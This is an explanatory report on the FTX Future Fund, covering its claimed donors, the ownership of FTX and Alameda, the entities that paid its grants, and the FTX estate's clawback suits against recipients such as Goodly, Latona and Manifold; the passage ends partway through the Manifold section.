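# The FTX Future Fund: where its money came from, who controlled it, and how the FTX Foundation was set up

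## What was the Future Fund, and who said they were paying for it?

The Future Fund was a grantmaking programme for causes affecting humanity's long-term future, including the safe development of artificial intelligence and the prevention of catastrophic pandemics. The FTX Foundation, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, ran it from February 2022 until FTX went bankrupt that November. The fund awarded well over $100 million in that time. Its staff had said that the Foundation's money came mainly from four people, all of whom worked for FTX or its sister trading firm, Alameda Research.

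### FTX, Alameda and earning to give

Alameda came first, founded by Sam Bankman-Fried and Tara Mac Aulay in November 2017. Bitcoin then sold for roughly 10% to 20% more in Japan than in the United States, and Alameda was set up to profit by buying in one country and selling in the other. This history comes from FTX Trading's *Complaint* (2023), one side's pleading in a lawsuit against Bankman-Fried's parents by the FTX estate (the bankrupt companies, seeking to recover money for creditors). John J. Ray III, the restructuring specialist who took over the companies on 11 November 2022, swore in *Declaration of John J. Ray III in Support of Chapter 11 Petitions* (2022) that Alameda was a "crypto hedge fund" trading for the account of its owners, which means that its gains and losses belonged to them and not to outside investors.

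FTX opened in May 2019 as an exchange where customers could deposit money or cryptocurrency and trade for a fee. It did not accept Americans. A separate company, FTX US, began serving them in January 2020.

Bankman-Fried presented all this as a way of raising money for charity. *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022) explains that proponents of "earning to give" encourage young people to take highly paid jobs so that they have more to give away, and reports that Bankman-Fried often told journalists this was his only reason for going into finance. The idea comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to wherever they do the most good. By June 2022 he had also signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise by very rich people to give away most of their wealth (Wang, 2022, *Giant crypto exchange founder Sam Bankman-Fried promises to give away...*).

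### The Foundation's first year

FTX announced the FTX Foundation on 8 February 2021 and promised it 1% of the exchange's net fee revenue. Customers would help choose the charities through the same voting system they used to pick which tokenized stocks FTX would list next. Bankman-Fried told The Block that FTX took in $85 million in fees in 2020 and expected $400 million in 2021, 1% of which would be $4 million (*Crypto exchange FTX to donate 1% of fee revenue to charities*, 2021).

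The FTX Foundation (2021) launched its first major programme, FTX Climate, on 27 July 2021. The programme bought just over $1 million of carbon offsets, committed more than $500,000 to climate research and policy groups, and set aside $1 million for removing carbon from the air. In the press release, the Foundation described itself as a "collective group" of Bankman-Fried's companies and related contributors, although its name suggests a single charity. In October 2021 it announced fellowships for people willing to work in the Bahamas, where FTX had its headquarters. FTX Community followed in February 2022 and covered global poverty, animal welfare and community outreach, according to the *FTX Foundation* entry on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site.

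Blockworks' *FTX Launches Philanthropic Fund With Plans To Deploy at Least $100M* reports that the 1% fee pledge had produced $9.5 million by the end of February 2022, and that customers had added $8.7 million of their own. The Future Fund planned to give away more than ten times the fee money within the year, so the pledge could not have paid for it.

### The launch and the funding statement

The Future Fund opened to the public on 28 February 2022. In its launch post, the Future Fund (2022) said it planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and could "in principle" deploy up to $1 billion. Its areas of interest included AI and biological risk, economic growth, better institutions, relations between great powers and effective altruism itself. It wanted projects that could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Nick Beckstead was chief executive, and the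 other three team members were Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Will MacAskill, a philosopher who had co-founded effective altruism. Applicants had until 21 March to apply and had to request at least $100,000.

The team wrote that the Future Fund was part of the FTX Foundation, "a philanthropic foundation funded primarily by Sam Bankman-Fried", and described how he had set out at age 20 to earn to give. They added that the Foundation also had "major contributions" from Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh.

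This is the organisation's own account. The team gave no amounts, so "primarily" could have meant 55% or 99%. It described who funded the Foundation as a whole, but said nothing separate about the Future Fund. Reuters' *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (2023) noted that the team also did not disclose an endowment, meaning assets already given to a charity to pay for future grants. The FTX estate has since alleged that the money came mainly from Alameda funds mixed with customers' deposits.

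All four donors had senior jobs at FTX or Alameda. Bankman-Fried was chief executive of FTX and, according to the estate, had also run Alameda until about October 2021. Ellison was Alameda's co-chief executive at the launch. Wang had co-founded FTX and was its chief technology officer, and Singh was its head of engineering. The estate also alleges that the four sat on the board of the Foundation's non-profit corporation, FTX Foundation, Inc., which became FTX Philanthropy later in 2022.

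### Four donors, one source of wealth

Having four major donors did not make the Future Fund safer than having one, because the donors' known wealth was in the same few companies. Normally, if one of four donors loses money or interest, a charity still has the other three.

| Company | Bankman-Fried | Wang | Singh | Other shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alameda Research LLC | 90% | 10% | none | none |
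| FTX Trading (ran FTX.com) | about 75% to 80%, through Paper Bird | none directly | none directly | about 20% to 25% |
| West Realm Shires (parent of FTX US) | 52.99% | 16.93% | 7.83% | 22.25% |

The estate's complaint and the ownership chart in *Supplemental Declaration of John J. Ray III* (Ray, 2022) give the same figures for Alameda and West Realm Shires. The figures for FTX Trading differ slightly. The estate alleged that Paper Bird, a holding company that Bankman-Fried wholly owned, held about 80%, whereas Ray's first declaration put Bankman-Fried's indirect stake at about 75%. Both numbers appear in the later filing. Wang also held a warrant to buy 24.9% of Paper Bird's shares, but he had not used it. Bankman-Fried still had the majority of every company in the table, and Ellison does not appear in it.

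The shares were worth billions, but only on paper. According to the estate, the purported values of FTX Trading and FTX US in January 2022 were $32 billion and $8 billion. At those valuations, Bankman-Fried's shares in FTX Trading would have been worth $24 billion to $25.6 billion, and his shares in FTX US another $4.2 billion. Together, that is more than the $22.5 billion that Blockworks estimated as his entire wealth when the Future Fund launched. Wang's shares would have been worth about $1.4 billion and Singh's about $0.6 billion, all of it in FTX US.

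Both exchanges were private companies, so an owner could not sell shares on a stock market to pay for a grant. The price of the shares also depended on investors continuing to believe in FTX.

Alameda was the other large asset, and it was not much more solid. Its balance sheet for 30 September 2022 listed $13.46 billion of assets, of which about $550 million was cash. The rest was mostly crypto assets, investments, and loans to related parties, at roughly $4 billion each. The loans went chiefly to Paper Bird, Bankman-Fried and Singh. Ray told the court he had no confidence in these figures, which were unaudited and which the companies had produced while Bankman-Fried controlled them. They are still useful as a guide to the kinds of assets Alameda held.

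FTX itself had issued some of the tokens in the wider group. The parent of FTX US, for example, had lent $250 million worth of one such token, FTT, to the crypto lender BlockFi. If confidence in FTX fell, a token like that would lose value along with FTX's shares.

The estate's administrators later calculated that FTX companies had paid $2.2 billion to Bankman-Fried, $587 million to Singh, $246 million to Wang and $6 million to Ellison, according to Blockworks' *FTX Transferred Over $3.2B to Bankman-Fried, Other Execs*. Ellison may have had other money, but if that $6 million was most of what she had, her "major" contribution must have been small compared with a $100 million budget.

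### What the fund granted, and what it paid

The best account of the grants is the fund's own, published at the end of June 2022. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022), in *Future Fund June 2022 Update*, reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, with about $25 million more likely soon. The money had moved through three channels:

- **Staff-led grants:** 25 awards, about $73 million. The fund's own team found these, including $15 million for Longview Philanthropy, itself a grantmaker.
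- **Regranting:** 168 awards, about $31 million. The fund gave more than 100 outside people budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each, and generally approved what they recommended after checking for risks and conflicts of interest.
- **Open call:** 69 awards, about $26 million, from more than 1,700 applications.

AI received 76 awards, more than any other area, but only $20 million. Biological risk and recovery from catastrophe received $30 million, and effective altruism received $34 million. The 41 awards of $500,000 or more accounted for $109 million of the total.

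It is less clear how much of this money was paid out. Reuters later described the $132 million as "spent", but Beckstead and colleagues had written only that they had "made" the grants, and a grant can be paid over several years. Later totals differ. Kahn reported that the fund said it had awarded $160 million by 1 September. According to a New York Times story carried by Khaleej Times, the FTX Foundation said in October that it had given away $140 million, only $90 million of it through the Future Fund. The reporters could not establish how much had reached recipients. In November Gamboa (2022), writing for the Associated Press, gave a figure of $190 million, but that covered both the Foundation and related non-profits.

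A running total should not drop from $160 million in September to $90 million in October, so the September figure most likely counted awards and the October figure something closer to payments. A person familiar with the matter told Financial Advisor that about $90 million of promised grants would never be paid. Adding that to the $90 million "given" makes $180 million, which fits if the fund awarded about another $20 million after 1 September. The $180 million total is a reconstruction and has not been audited.

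Individual cases also show that the public list of grants is not a reliable record of payments. The fund listed $7.5 million for Our World in Data, a publisher of data on global problems, but Max Roser, the publisher's founder, told Kahn that its trustees had turned the offer down after due diligence and that it had received no money. A commenter on the Future Fund launch post noticed that a $470,000 grant to Charity Entrepreneurship, listed on the website on 31 August, was later no longer there.

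The Goodly Institute, a non-profit that the FTX estate is suing, received $500,000 from the Foundation's non-profit corporation on 8 March 2022 and another $185,000 on 17 October 2022, less than four weeks before FTX filed for bankruptcy. The payment details come from the US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware's *Memorandum Order Regarding Defendant's Motion to Dismiss the Complaint* of February 2026, which takes the estate's allegations as true for the purpose of deciding whether the case can go on.

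### Timeline

- **November 2017:** Bankman-Fried and Mac Aulay found Alameda.
- **May 2019:** FTX.com opens.
- **8 February 2021:** FTX announces the FTX Foundation.
- **27 July 2021:** The Foundation launches FTX Climate.
- **28 February 2022:** The Future Fund launches and opens its call for applications.
- **30 June 2022:** The fund reports $132 million in grants and investments.
- **1 September 2022:** The fund's total for awards reaches $160 million.
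- **9 November 2022:** FTX stops processing customer withdrawals, and two US regulators announce an investigation, as ION Analytics reported.
- **10 November 2022:** The Future Fund's team resigns in an open letter. The team wrote that there were "many committed grants" the fund would be unable to honour, according to Fortune (2022).
- **11 November 2022:** Bankman-Fried resigns as chief executive and FTX files for bankruptcy.

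## Which legal entities paid the grants, and who governed them?

The Future Fund was a programme, not a legal entity, so some legal entity had to pay each grant. FTX used the name "FTX Foundation" for all its philanthropy, so the name alone does not identify the payer. A corporation called FTX Foundation, Inc. did exist, but it was only one of several possible payers.

### How a grant could reach a recipient

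In the comments under the Future Fund's launch post, an applicant wrote that they needed to know exactly which entity would provide the money. Beckstead replied that the team had "a number of entities" and that the choice depended on the circumstances. He said the money might come from FTX Foundation, Inc., a board member's donor-advised fund, or "something else if it's a for-profit investment".

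Grants paid by FTX Foundation, Inc. were the simplest case. The corporation's directors were responsible for its money, and recipients got an ordinary grant from a non-profit. Recipients waiting for a second instalment depended on the corporation still having money when it was due.

A donor-advised fund is an account at a sponsoring charity. The donor recommends grants, but the charity legally owns the money and can refuse. The recipient would have dealt with that charity, which would have had the final say, rather than the board member or Beckstead's team. Because the money already belongs to the charity, a donor who goes broke cannot simply stop the payment. The applicant, who preferred a UK charity, asked which one held the account, but nobody replied beneath the question.

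An investment buys an asset, such as shares, so it matters who will own it. Beckstead did not name the entity that would own the asset.

It can be hard to tell who paid a grant, even after the fact. The FTX estate argued that the $500,000 the Goodly Institute received in March 2022 came directly from a bankrupt company's bank account, but the US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware found this unclear. The estate's complaint had traced the payment to a "Prime Trust – FTX account" without naming the account's holder, and had also said the money passed through the Foundation's non-profit corporation.

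### The universities' questions

University offices needed these details before they could process an application. Staff preparing an application at UC Berkeley asked for the Foundation's full name, its address and its charitable status in the Bahamas. UC Santa Cruz wanted to add the Foundation to its database of sponsors and posted its request twice, months apart. Another commenter presumed that nobody had answered the first post. One applicant who asked for a postal address was given one in Berkeley, California.

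UC Irvine's staff could not confirm that the FTX Foundation had 501(c)(3) status, the US tax exemption for charities. They wrote that state tax law and university policy required them to confirm it, and asked for the Foundation's exemption letter. Without the letter, Irvine could only apply using its full federally approved overhead rate, but Beckstead had capped universities' overheads at 10% of a project's direct costs, so a missing letter could block an application.

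The court described FTX Foundation, Inc. as a "non-profit corporation", but that does not answer Irvine's question. Founders can create a non-profit by filing papers with a state, but the Internal Revenue Service decides whether it is exempt from federal tax.

In January 2022, Joseph Bankman, Bankman-Fried's father and a professor of tax law at Stanford, listed ways the group had considered making Bankman-Fried's money available. The list, in a message that FTX Trading quotes in its complaint against Bankman, included "our own 501(c)(3)", a foreign entity with a similar charter, and Alameda itself as a public benefit corporation. Bankman evidently thought the group had a tax-exempt charity, or soon would, but he did not name it. An exemption letter or a tax return would be much better evidence than a passing remark.

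### Who controlled FTX Foundation, Inc.?

The estate alleges that Bankman-Fried was the corporation's sole member and that its chief executive sat on the board with the four major donors, whom the estate calls the FTX insiders. The US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware repeated these allegations in its Goodly ruling but did not test them.

A non-profit corporation has no shareholders, but its members can play a similar role. Under Delaware's corporation law, voting members normally elect the directors, can remove them and can change the bylaws, unless the corporation's own rules differ. A sole member casts every vote. The court did not mention where FTX Foundation, Inc. was incorporated, so Delaware law is only a guide to a sole member's usual powers. Bankman-Fried's actual powers would be in the corporation's charter and bylaws.

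If Bankman-Fried had the usual powers of a sole member, the chief executive's seat on the board gave little protection. On a board of five, the four insiders could have outvoted the chief executive, though the estate alleges only that the directors "included" these people, so there may have been others. If some of the insiders had sided with the chief executive, Bankman-Fried could have replaced them. However, a sole member does not own a charity's money, and the directors have a legal duty to spend it on the charity's purposes.

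In its complaint against Bankman-Fried's parents, the FTX Trading estate dates the corporation's change of name to FTX Philanthropy to "late 2022" in one paragraph and July 2022 in another. July is more precise, but it isn't usually considered late in the year.

The estate itself was still using the old name in 2024, when it listed "FTX Foundation" as a defendant alongside Lightcone Infrastructure and the Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit that teaches reasoning skills, according to PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024). The corporation was not among the companies that filed for bankruptcy, so the estate did not automatically take over its assets.

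### Who chose the grants?

The Future Fund's team set the overhead policy, read the applications, and decided whether to hold another open call. The team also told a commenter on the Future Fund's post that there was "internal disagreement" about which causes should come first, which suggests that it had real discretion over grants, whoever controlled the board. Avital Balwit had joined the original team of four by November 2022, when all five signed the resignation letter.

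The regrantors also had a good deal of influence. They accounted for almost two-thirds of the awards the fund had reported by the end of June 2022 but less than a quarter of the money, and they needed the team's approval to release any of it.

Bankman-Fried's role is less clear. The estate alleges that money for both Goodly grants moved "at the direction of the FTX Insiders", but the court mentions no supporting meeting, vote or message in its summary. The insiders might have picked Goodly themselves, approved a grant that the staff had picked, or only moved money into the account that the staff used. Any of these could count as "direction", but the allegation would conflict with the team's own description of how it chose grants only if the insiders picked Goodly. The court could let the case proceed without deciding which of these happened.

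### Joseph Bankman's gifts

More is known about gifts outside the Future Fund, mainly because the estate sued Bankman-Fried's parents. Around 28 December 2021, Joseph Bankman signed an employment agreement as Senior Advisor to the FTX Foundation, with a salary of $200,000. Two weeks later he complained that he was "supposed to be getting $1M/yr". According to FTX Trading, his employer was FTX US, the American exchange. He kept the post until FTX filed for bankruptcy.

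The estate alleges that in 2022 Bankman wrote to the Foundation's chief executive that he and Sam had just talked and agreed to send requests "like this" to Bankman, who would talk to marketing and make the decisions. "We'd fund them from FTX or Alameda", he wrote, and he would decide whether to put each gift under FTX Community. On this account, Bankman could approve a gift, have a trading firm pay for it, and decide separately whether it counted as the Foundation's. FTX Community was not the Future Fund, and the message does not describe how Beckstead's team worked.

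The estate also alleges that Bankman steered more than $5.5 million to Stanford, his own employer, between November 2021 and May 2022. It describes these gifts, and two later ones, as coming from several different companies:

| When | Gift | Alleged payer |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | $500,000 to Stanford | Paper Bird, with money received from FTX Trading the same day |
| A few months after February 2022 | About $4 million for pandemic preparedness | Alameda Research Ltd., in Bitcoin |
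| After March 2022 | First $500,000 of a $1.5 million gift from the FTX Foundation | Alameda Research Ltd. |
| After July 2022 | $10,000 for a blockchain conference | FTX US |
| Weeks before the collapse | $500,000 to Stanford Law School | FTX US |

The $1.5 million gift is the clearest example of the named donor differing from the payer. Bankman proposed it to the Foundation's chief executive, wrote that he wanted to "be respectful of your approval process", and suggested that someone from the Foundation sign the agreement. The Foundation apparently had an approval process, but Alameda paid the first instalment.

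Some of this has an innocent explanation. Bankman wanted Paper Bird, Bankman-Fried's holding company, to make the November gift because it "can use the deduction", and companies often choose a payer for tax reasons. He was also open with colleagues about what he was doing. The estate alleges that the group was insolvent or close to it, and that the gifts benefited Bankman rather than the companies that paid.

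Lawyers for Bankman and for Barbara Fried, Bankman-Fried's mother, called the claims completely false when the estate sued in September 2023. The estate amended its complaint on 15 March 2024. Eleven days later the court approved a third agreement extending the parents' deadline to respond, according to PacerMonitor's *Alameda Research LLC et al v. Bankman et al*.

### Latona

Much larger sums went through Latona Bioscience Group, a non-profit company in the Bahamas. On 19 July 2023 the estate sued to recover about $71.5 million that had gone into life-science companies. It claimed that the payments were fraudulent transfers, which a bankruptcy estate can undo if the payer meant to cheat creditors, or was insolvent and got too little in return. OffshoreAlert's *Alameda Research* lists the defendants as Latona, the FTX Foundation, six life-science companies, Bankman-Fried, Beckstead and Ross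 Rheingans-Yoo, who led Latona.

The estate called Latona a "sham non-profit company", according to The Block's *FTX administrators file to recover $71M* (2023). The estate alleged that Latona and the Foundation had spent mixed customer and company money for Bankman-Fried's "personal aggrandizement", and that he expected the payments to bring him goodwill and political influence.

Rheingans-Yoo denied this. He told the court that Latona was a properly organised non-profit and that its money came from loan agreements with Alameda, according to Bloomberg's *FTX Employee Recruited by Sam Bankman-Fried Wants $275,000 Bonus* (2023). He described meeting the founders and executives of possible recipients, and swore that he had known nothing about the fraud. He and the estate disagree about Latona's purpose, but both say that Alameda supplied money.

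*TOGETHER Files 2 extra*, a Do Your Own Research blog post critical of one of the recipients, lists Latona's directors as Bankman-Fried, Rheingans-Yoo and Valdez Russell, a former communications executive at FTX's Bahamian company. About $53.25 million went to Platform Life Sciences, which runs a clinical trial called TOGETHER, and $17.75 million to the other five companies. In return, Latona got shares, rights to future shares and a claim on future royalties. This looks like the "something else" that Beckstead had mentioned for investments, although nothing here shows that the Future Fund's team selected the companies.

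The blog also dates Latona's incorporation to 9 May 2022, but The Block reported that the investments began in February. If both dates are right, some other entity must have made the first payments.

The estate did not allege that Beckstead or Rheingans-Yoo knew about the misuse of customer deposits. It accused Rheingans-Yoo of helping Bankman-Fried breach his duties to the companies, which Rheingans-Yoo denied. Eight months before the suit, Beckstead had signed the resignation letter, in which the team wrote that they had fundamental questions about the legitimacy of the businesses funding them. The letter was a reaction to FTX's collapse and does not answer the estate's claims against him.

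By November 2023 most of the defendants had reached a tentative settlement. According to Do Your Own Research, Latona would hand over its interests in the five smaller companies, and the estate would drop its other claims against the parties to the deal, including Beckstead. The court paused the case against Beckstead and those five companies. But the deal depended on the estate accepting Rheingans-Yoo's claim for $993,611.08 in pay, which the estate disputed.

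Platform Life Sciences did not join the deal and argued that the court had no jurisdiction over it because it was a Canadian company. In *Alameda Research Ltd. & FTX Trading Ltd. v. Platform Life Sciences Inc*, Judge Dorsey (2023) rejected this argument for the time being and allowed the estate to gather more evidence about the company's American ties. He also called the chief executive's testimony "not credible", but did not rule on whether the payments were fraudulent transfers.

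### The Rheingans-Yoo bonus

Rheingans-Yoo's claim for pay is evidence about who employed the philanthropy's staff. Bankman-Fried recruited him in early 2022 and set out in a Google Doc that he would be a programme officer of the FTX Foundation with a base salary of $100,000. He would also get a cash bonus and, in the words of his court filing, "a separate right to direct to charity a payment" equal to the bonus (The Daily Hodl, 2023). FTX paid him $375,000 of the bonus about two months before it went bankrupt. He claimed another $275,000 for himself and $650,000 for charity.

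His title was at the Foundation, but he sought the money from the bankrupt companies, and FTX Foundation, Inc. was not one of them. The estate's advisers did not dispute that FTX had owed him a bonus, but argued that he had chosen to take part of it as options in FTX's corporate affiliates, which he denied. A charity cannot normally offer its staff options in someone else's business. Bankman also had a Foundation title, a salary from FTX US and options on FTX shares. Someone paid this way has a personal stake in the company's success, which is a conflict of interest if part of the job is to ask where the money comes from. However, neither man was on the Future Fund's team, so their contracts do not show who paid Beckstead or Aschenbrenner.

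By 2025 the dispute was over the $650,000 meant for charity. *Ex-FTX Employee Fights to Give Bonus to Effective Altruist Group* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that Rheingans-Yoo wanted to send it to Manifold for Charity, a non-profit with ties to effective altruism, and that he accused the FTX Recovery Trust, which now acts for the estate, of a "vendetta". He also asked the court to sanction the trust. *FTX Trust Fights To Claw Back $650K Charity Donation* (Perera, 2025) reports that the trust called this request a tactic to deter it from pursuing its claims.

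On 20 January 2026, Judge Karen Owens ruled for Rheingans-Yoo. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-FTX Employee Can Give Bonus to Effective Altruism Group* (2026) reports that she found the trust had no credible basis for opposing the gift, and names the recipient as 1Day Sooner, another non-profit. According to Sullivan's *FTX Trust Hit With Sanctions After Ch. 11 Donation Fight Loss* (2026), the judge also said that the trust's efforts had harmed everyone involved, and the trust faced sanctions.

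The trust filed notice of appeal two days later (Bloomberg Law, *FTX Trust to Appeal Over Ex-Employee's Donation of Bonus Pay*, 2026). The federal district court in Delaware opened the appeal on 23 January (Lever, *FTX Trust To Appeal Loss On Ch. 11 Charity Claim Dispute*, 2026).

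## Where did the money actually come from?

The FTX estate alleges that most of the FTX Foundation's money came from Alameda, after FTX had mixed it with customers' deposits. Bankman-Fried and the Future Fund's team had said publicly that the money came from the four donors' fortunes and a share of FTX's fees. There is strong evidence that FTX misused customers' money on a huge scale, and some evidence that this money paid for grants, but only a handful of grants can be traced through public documents.

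### Fees and personal fortunes

FTX's pledge of 1% of its fees was far too small to pay for the Future Fund. To cover the $132 million in awards the fund had reported by June 2022, FTX would have needed $13.2 billion in fees, 33 times what Bankman-Fried had expected for 2021.

According to the estate, Bankman-Fried pledged that FTX would give "at least 1%" of its fees, so it could give more without breaking the promise. The US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware repeated this version of the pledge in its Goodly ruling.

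The donors' fortunes are harder to rule out as a source. The donors couldn't easily sell their shares in private companies, but they could borrow. Ray found a balance sheet for September 2022 that listed loans from Alameda companies of $1 billion to Bankman-Fried, $543 million to Singh and $2.3 billion to Paper Bird. If Bankman-Fried borrowed from Alameda and donated the money, the Future Fund's team could call it his contribution while the estate called it Alameda's. Ray did not connect these loans to the Foundation, so this is only one way both accounts could be partly right.

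### How customers' money could reach a charity

When a customer deposits $1,000 with an exchange, the balance on the customer's screen only records what the exchange owes. It will still be $1,000 if somebody at the exchange spends the money. The customer finds out when too many people try to withdraw at once.

On the estate's account, the money could reach a charity in four steps:

1. Customers wired dollars to bank accounts belonging to Alameda or its subsidiary North Dimension, and FTX credited them with the same amount on the exchange.
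2. Alameda could also draw on customers' assets through FTX.com itself. The exchange normally sold a trader's holdings automatically when losses grew too large, but Alameda had a secret exemption from parts of this system.
3. FTX and Alameda put company money into the same accounts and used them for trading, investments and other spending.
4. Money went from these accounts to the Foundation, which passed it on as grants, or went straight from the accounts to the recipients.

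In his sworn declaration of 17 November 2022, six days after he took over, Ray described both the exemption and software that concealed the misuse of customer funds. He wrote then only of "potential commingling", meaning that the companies might have mixed money belonging to different owners. But in a June 2023 statement with the estate's second interim report, which The Block quoted, he said that FTX had mixed customers' deposits with company funds since the exchange opened.

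The estate's second interim report comes closest to direct evidence of where the grant money came from. It lists four bank accounts that funded the Foundation's grants, all of which held a mixture of customer and company money. Two of them were among the main accounts for customers' deposits.

The estate also gives two examples of grants paid directly from North Dimension's deposit account, without passing through the Foundation's bank accounts. On 19 May 2022 the Foundation authorised $300,000 for someone to write a book about how to work out humans' utility function, a mathematical description of what people want. On 30 June it granted $400,000 to an organisation that made animated videos about rationalist and effective altruist ideas. The estate attributes both grants to the Foundation without naming the Future Fund, although both would have suited the fund's interests.

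These examples show which account paid, but not whose money it was. If an account holds $60 from customers and $40 from the company, and $10 goes to a charity, the payment itself doesn't show whose $10 was spent. A court can apply a rule, such as assuming that the company spends its own money first, but the answer then depends on the rule. Finance Magnates' *FTX Bankruptcy Team Releases Second Investigative Report; $7B Recovered* quotes Ray as calling it "extremely challenging" to separate the group's operating money from customers' deposits, even with experts in forensic accounting.

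Poor record-keeping made this worse. Ray told the court in his declaration that the group had no accurate list of its bank accounts. Staff requested payments in an online chat, where supervisors approved them with personalised emojis. Bankman-Fried often used messaging apps that deleted messages automatically, and he encouraged employees to use them too. Ray believed that many employees, including some senior executives, had not known about the shortfalls, but he did not discuss the Future Fund's team.

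Grants account for very little of the missing money. FTX owed its customers about $8.7 billion, according to The Block, so even if all $132 million in grants had come from customers' money, that would be about 1.5% of the debt. Finance Magnates reports that about $6.4 billion of the debt was in ordinary currency and stablecoins, which are tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar.

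The estate is suing recipients to get money back, so it has an interest in how people read this evidence, but its bank records are still much better evidence than the Future Fund's one-sentence list of donors.

### What the jury decided

Prosecutors presented similar evidence to a federal jury in New York in October 2023. Peter Easton, an accounting professor who had traced the money for them, testified that customers' funds had gone into investments, property, political donations and charity. Ellison, Wang and Singh, who had pleaded guilty, also testified against Bankman-Fried.

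On 2 November 2023 the jury convicted Bankman-Fried on all seven counts of fraud and conspiracy. He received 25 years in prison and Ellison two, while Wang and Singh avoided prison (Piancey, 2026, *Manifund hires Caroline Ellison while fighting FTX over $1.5M*). All four of the Future Fund's named donors have been convicted of crimes connected to the businesses that made them rich.

The jury found beyond reasonable doubt that Bankman-Fried had defrauded FTX's customers, so the verdict establishes much more than the estate's allegations can. The jurors did not have to decide which grants, if any, were made with customers' money. Bankman-Fried asked the Supreme Court in September 2026 to hear his case, but the conviction stands unless a court overturns it.

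### The Goodly case

The most detailed answer so far on whether a charity legally has to return the money concerns the Goodly Institute, also known as Goodly Labs. The FTX estate sued the institute on 8 November 2024 for the $685,000 it had received in two payments.

These payments may not have been Future Fund grants. The US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware described Goodly as a non-profit focused on artificial intelligence, one of the fund's main interests, but did not mention the Future Fund. The first payment came eight days after the fund launched and 13 days before its application deadline, so it is unlikely to have been an open-call award. It could have been a grant found by staff or a regrantor, or it could have come from another part of the Foundation. The second payment came in October, when the Future Fund was still operating.

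The estate says that both were fraudulent transfers. A transfer is an "actual" fraudulent transfer if the payer intended to cheat creditors. It is a "constructive" one, whatever the intent, if the payer was insolvent and got too little in return. Gifts by an insolvent donor usually fit the second definition, since donors normally get nothing of financial value back. Time limits and an exception for some charitable gifts can still protect recipients.

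For either kind, the estate has to show that the bankrupt companies had an interest in the money. Goodly argued that they had none, because the estate's complaint named the Foundation's non-profit corporation as the "Transferor", and that corporation was not bankrupt. Goodly relied on *NewStarcom*, a 2020 decision in which the federal appeals court covering Delaware held that a transfer by a non-bankrupt entity does not create this kind of liability. In that case, a buyer had acquired assets from a non-bankrupt subsidiary, and the plaintiff had not explained how the bankrupt company's own property had changed hands.

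The estate had two main ways around this. The first was to treat the steps as one transaction. It alleged that each payment went from the bankrupt companies through the Foundation's corporation to Goodly in a single day. If so, the corporation did little more than pass the money on.

The second was the alter ego theory, under which a court ignores the separation between two entities because one was in effect the other. The estate pointed to the FTX insiders' control of both the companies and the charity, the customer money that allegedly funded the charity, and the fact that the charity stopped operating when FTX collapsed. The estate's complaint did not use the words "alter ego", but Judge Owens considered the argument because Goodly had anticipated and answered it.

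On 27 February 2026 Owens let the fraudulent transfer claims go ahead. She found that the estate had alleged enough to support both theories. She distinguished *NewStarcom* and the other cases Goodly cited because the plaintiffs in those cases had not alleged facts showing that a bankrupt company's assets had moved.

At this stage the court had to assume that the estate's allegations were true. Owens did not find that Goodly received customers' money, or that the Foundation's corporation was FTX's alter ego. She noted that public reports supported the allegations of poor controls and mixed funds, but the reports she cited were Ray's two interim reports, which come from the estate's side.

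Some of the allegations would also fit an honest corporate foundation. A company that funds its own charity may well send money on the day a grant is due, and the same people may sit on both boards. The charity would probably also close if the company went bankrupt. The alleged fraud and mixed accounts make this case unusual, so the estate will need evidence of both for the Goodly payments in particular.

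Goodly also reserved the right to argue that the estate cannot use the alter ego theory to claim property. Courts more often use the theory to make an owner pay a company's debts. Owens assumed for the purposes of the motion that the estate could use it to claim property, and cited a 2025 decision from Connecticut as support.

The choice between these theories matters a lot to other recipients because the estate has to prove the single-transaction theory one payment at a time. If a court decided instead that the Foundation's corporation was FTX's alter ego, the estate could make the same argument about every grant the corporation paid, including grants from money that had sat in its account for months. Ray listed the corporation as still holding about $10.9 million in cash when FTX went bankrupt.

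The two grants from North Dimension's account are simpler because the money went straight from a bankrupt company to the recipient, so the recipient could not use Goodly's argument. Goodly could not use it for its March payment either if the estate could show that the payment was direct.

### Did the donations further the fraud?

Goodly also argued that nothing connected its grants to the FTX insiders' fraud. To claim actual fraud, the estate had to explain how these particular payments helped the scheme.

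The estate alleged that the insiders used donations to improve their reputations. Owens noted that the complaint did not state the rest of the argument, so she supplied it herself. She reasoned that a good reputation helped hide the fraud and encouraged outsiders to keep investing in FTX and doing business with it. This helped the business grow, and Bankman-Fried allegedly planned to use that growth to replace the missing customer money.

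This is plausible for the donations as a whole, because journalists often wrote about Bankman-Fried's giving and it was a large part of his public image. It is less convincing for a single $185,000 payment to a small non-profit, which few investors would have noticed. Owens relied on the "collective" effect of the donations, and if other judges do the same, almost any Foundation grant could count as part of the scheme. By contrast, in an October 2024 decision in the same bankruptcy, the court found nothing in the pleadings to explain how buying a company had furthered the fraud.

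Owens accepted that charitable gifts can have a legitimate business purpose, but said the complaint contained no facts suggesting one here. Goodly may be able to make this argument again once there is evidence.

Owens dismissed the estate's last claim, unjust enrichment, which would have required Goodly to return money it had no justification for keeping. Under Delaware law, such a claim usually requires that the recipient did something wrong or was at least closely aligned with the wrongdoer. The US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware found that the estate had not alleged that Goodly knew about the fraud or misbehaved when it accepted the donations. Owens gave the estate 30 days to ask for permission to amend the claim.

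One claim failed because Goodly appeared innocent, but the others remained. Fraudulent transfer claims depend mainly on the payer's intentions and finances, so a charity can face a demand for repayment even if it did nothing wrong.

### Manifold, Nonlinear and a customer's donation

The link to the Future Fund is clearer in the estate's suit against Manifold Markets, which runs a prediction market where people bet play money on future events. In March 2022, Manifold Markets applied to the fund for $500,000 to set up a charitable arm, Manifold for Charity, now called Manifund. The estate sued Manifold Markets for $508,000 in 2024. In July 2025 it added the charity as a defendant and raised its demand to at least $1,508,000, according to Piancey.

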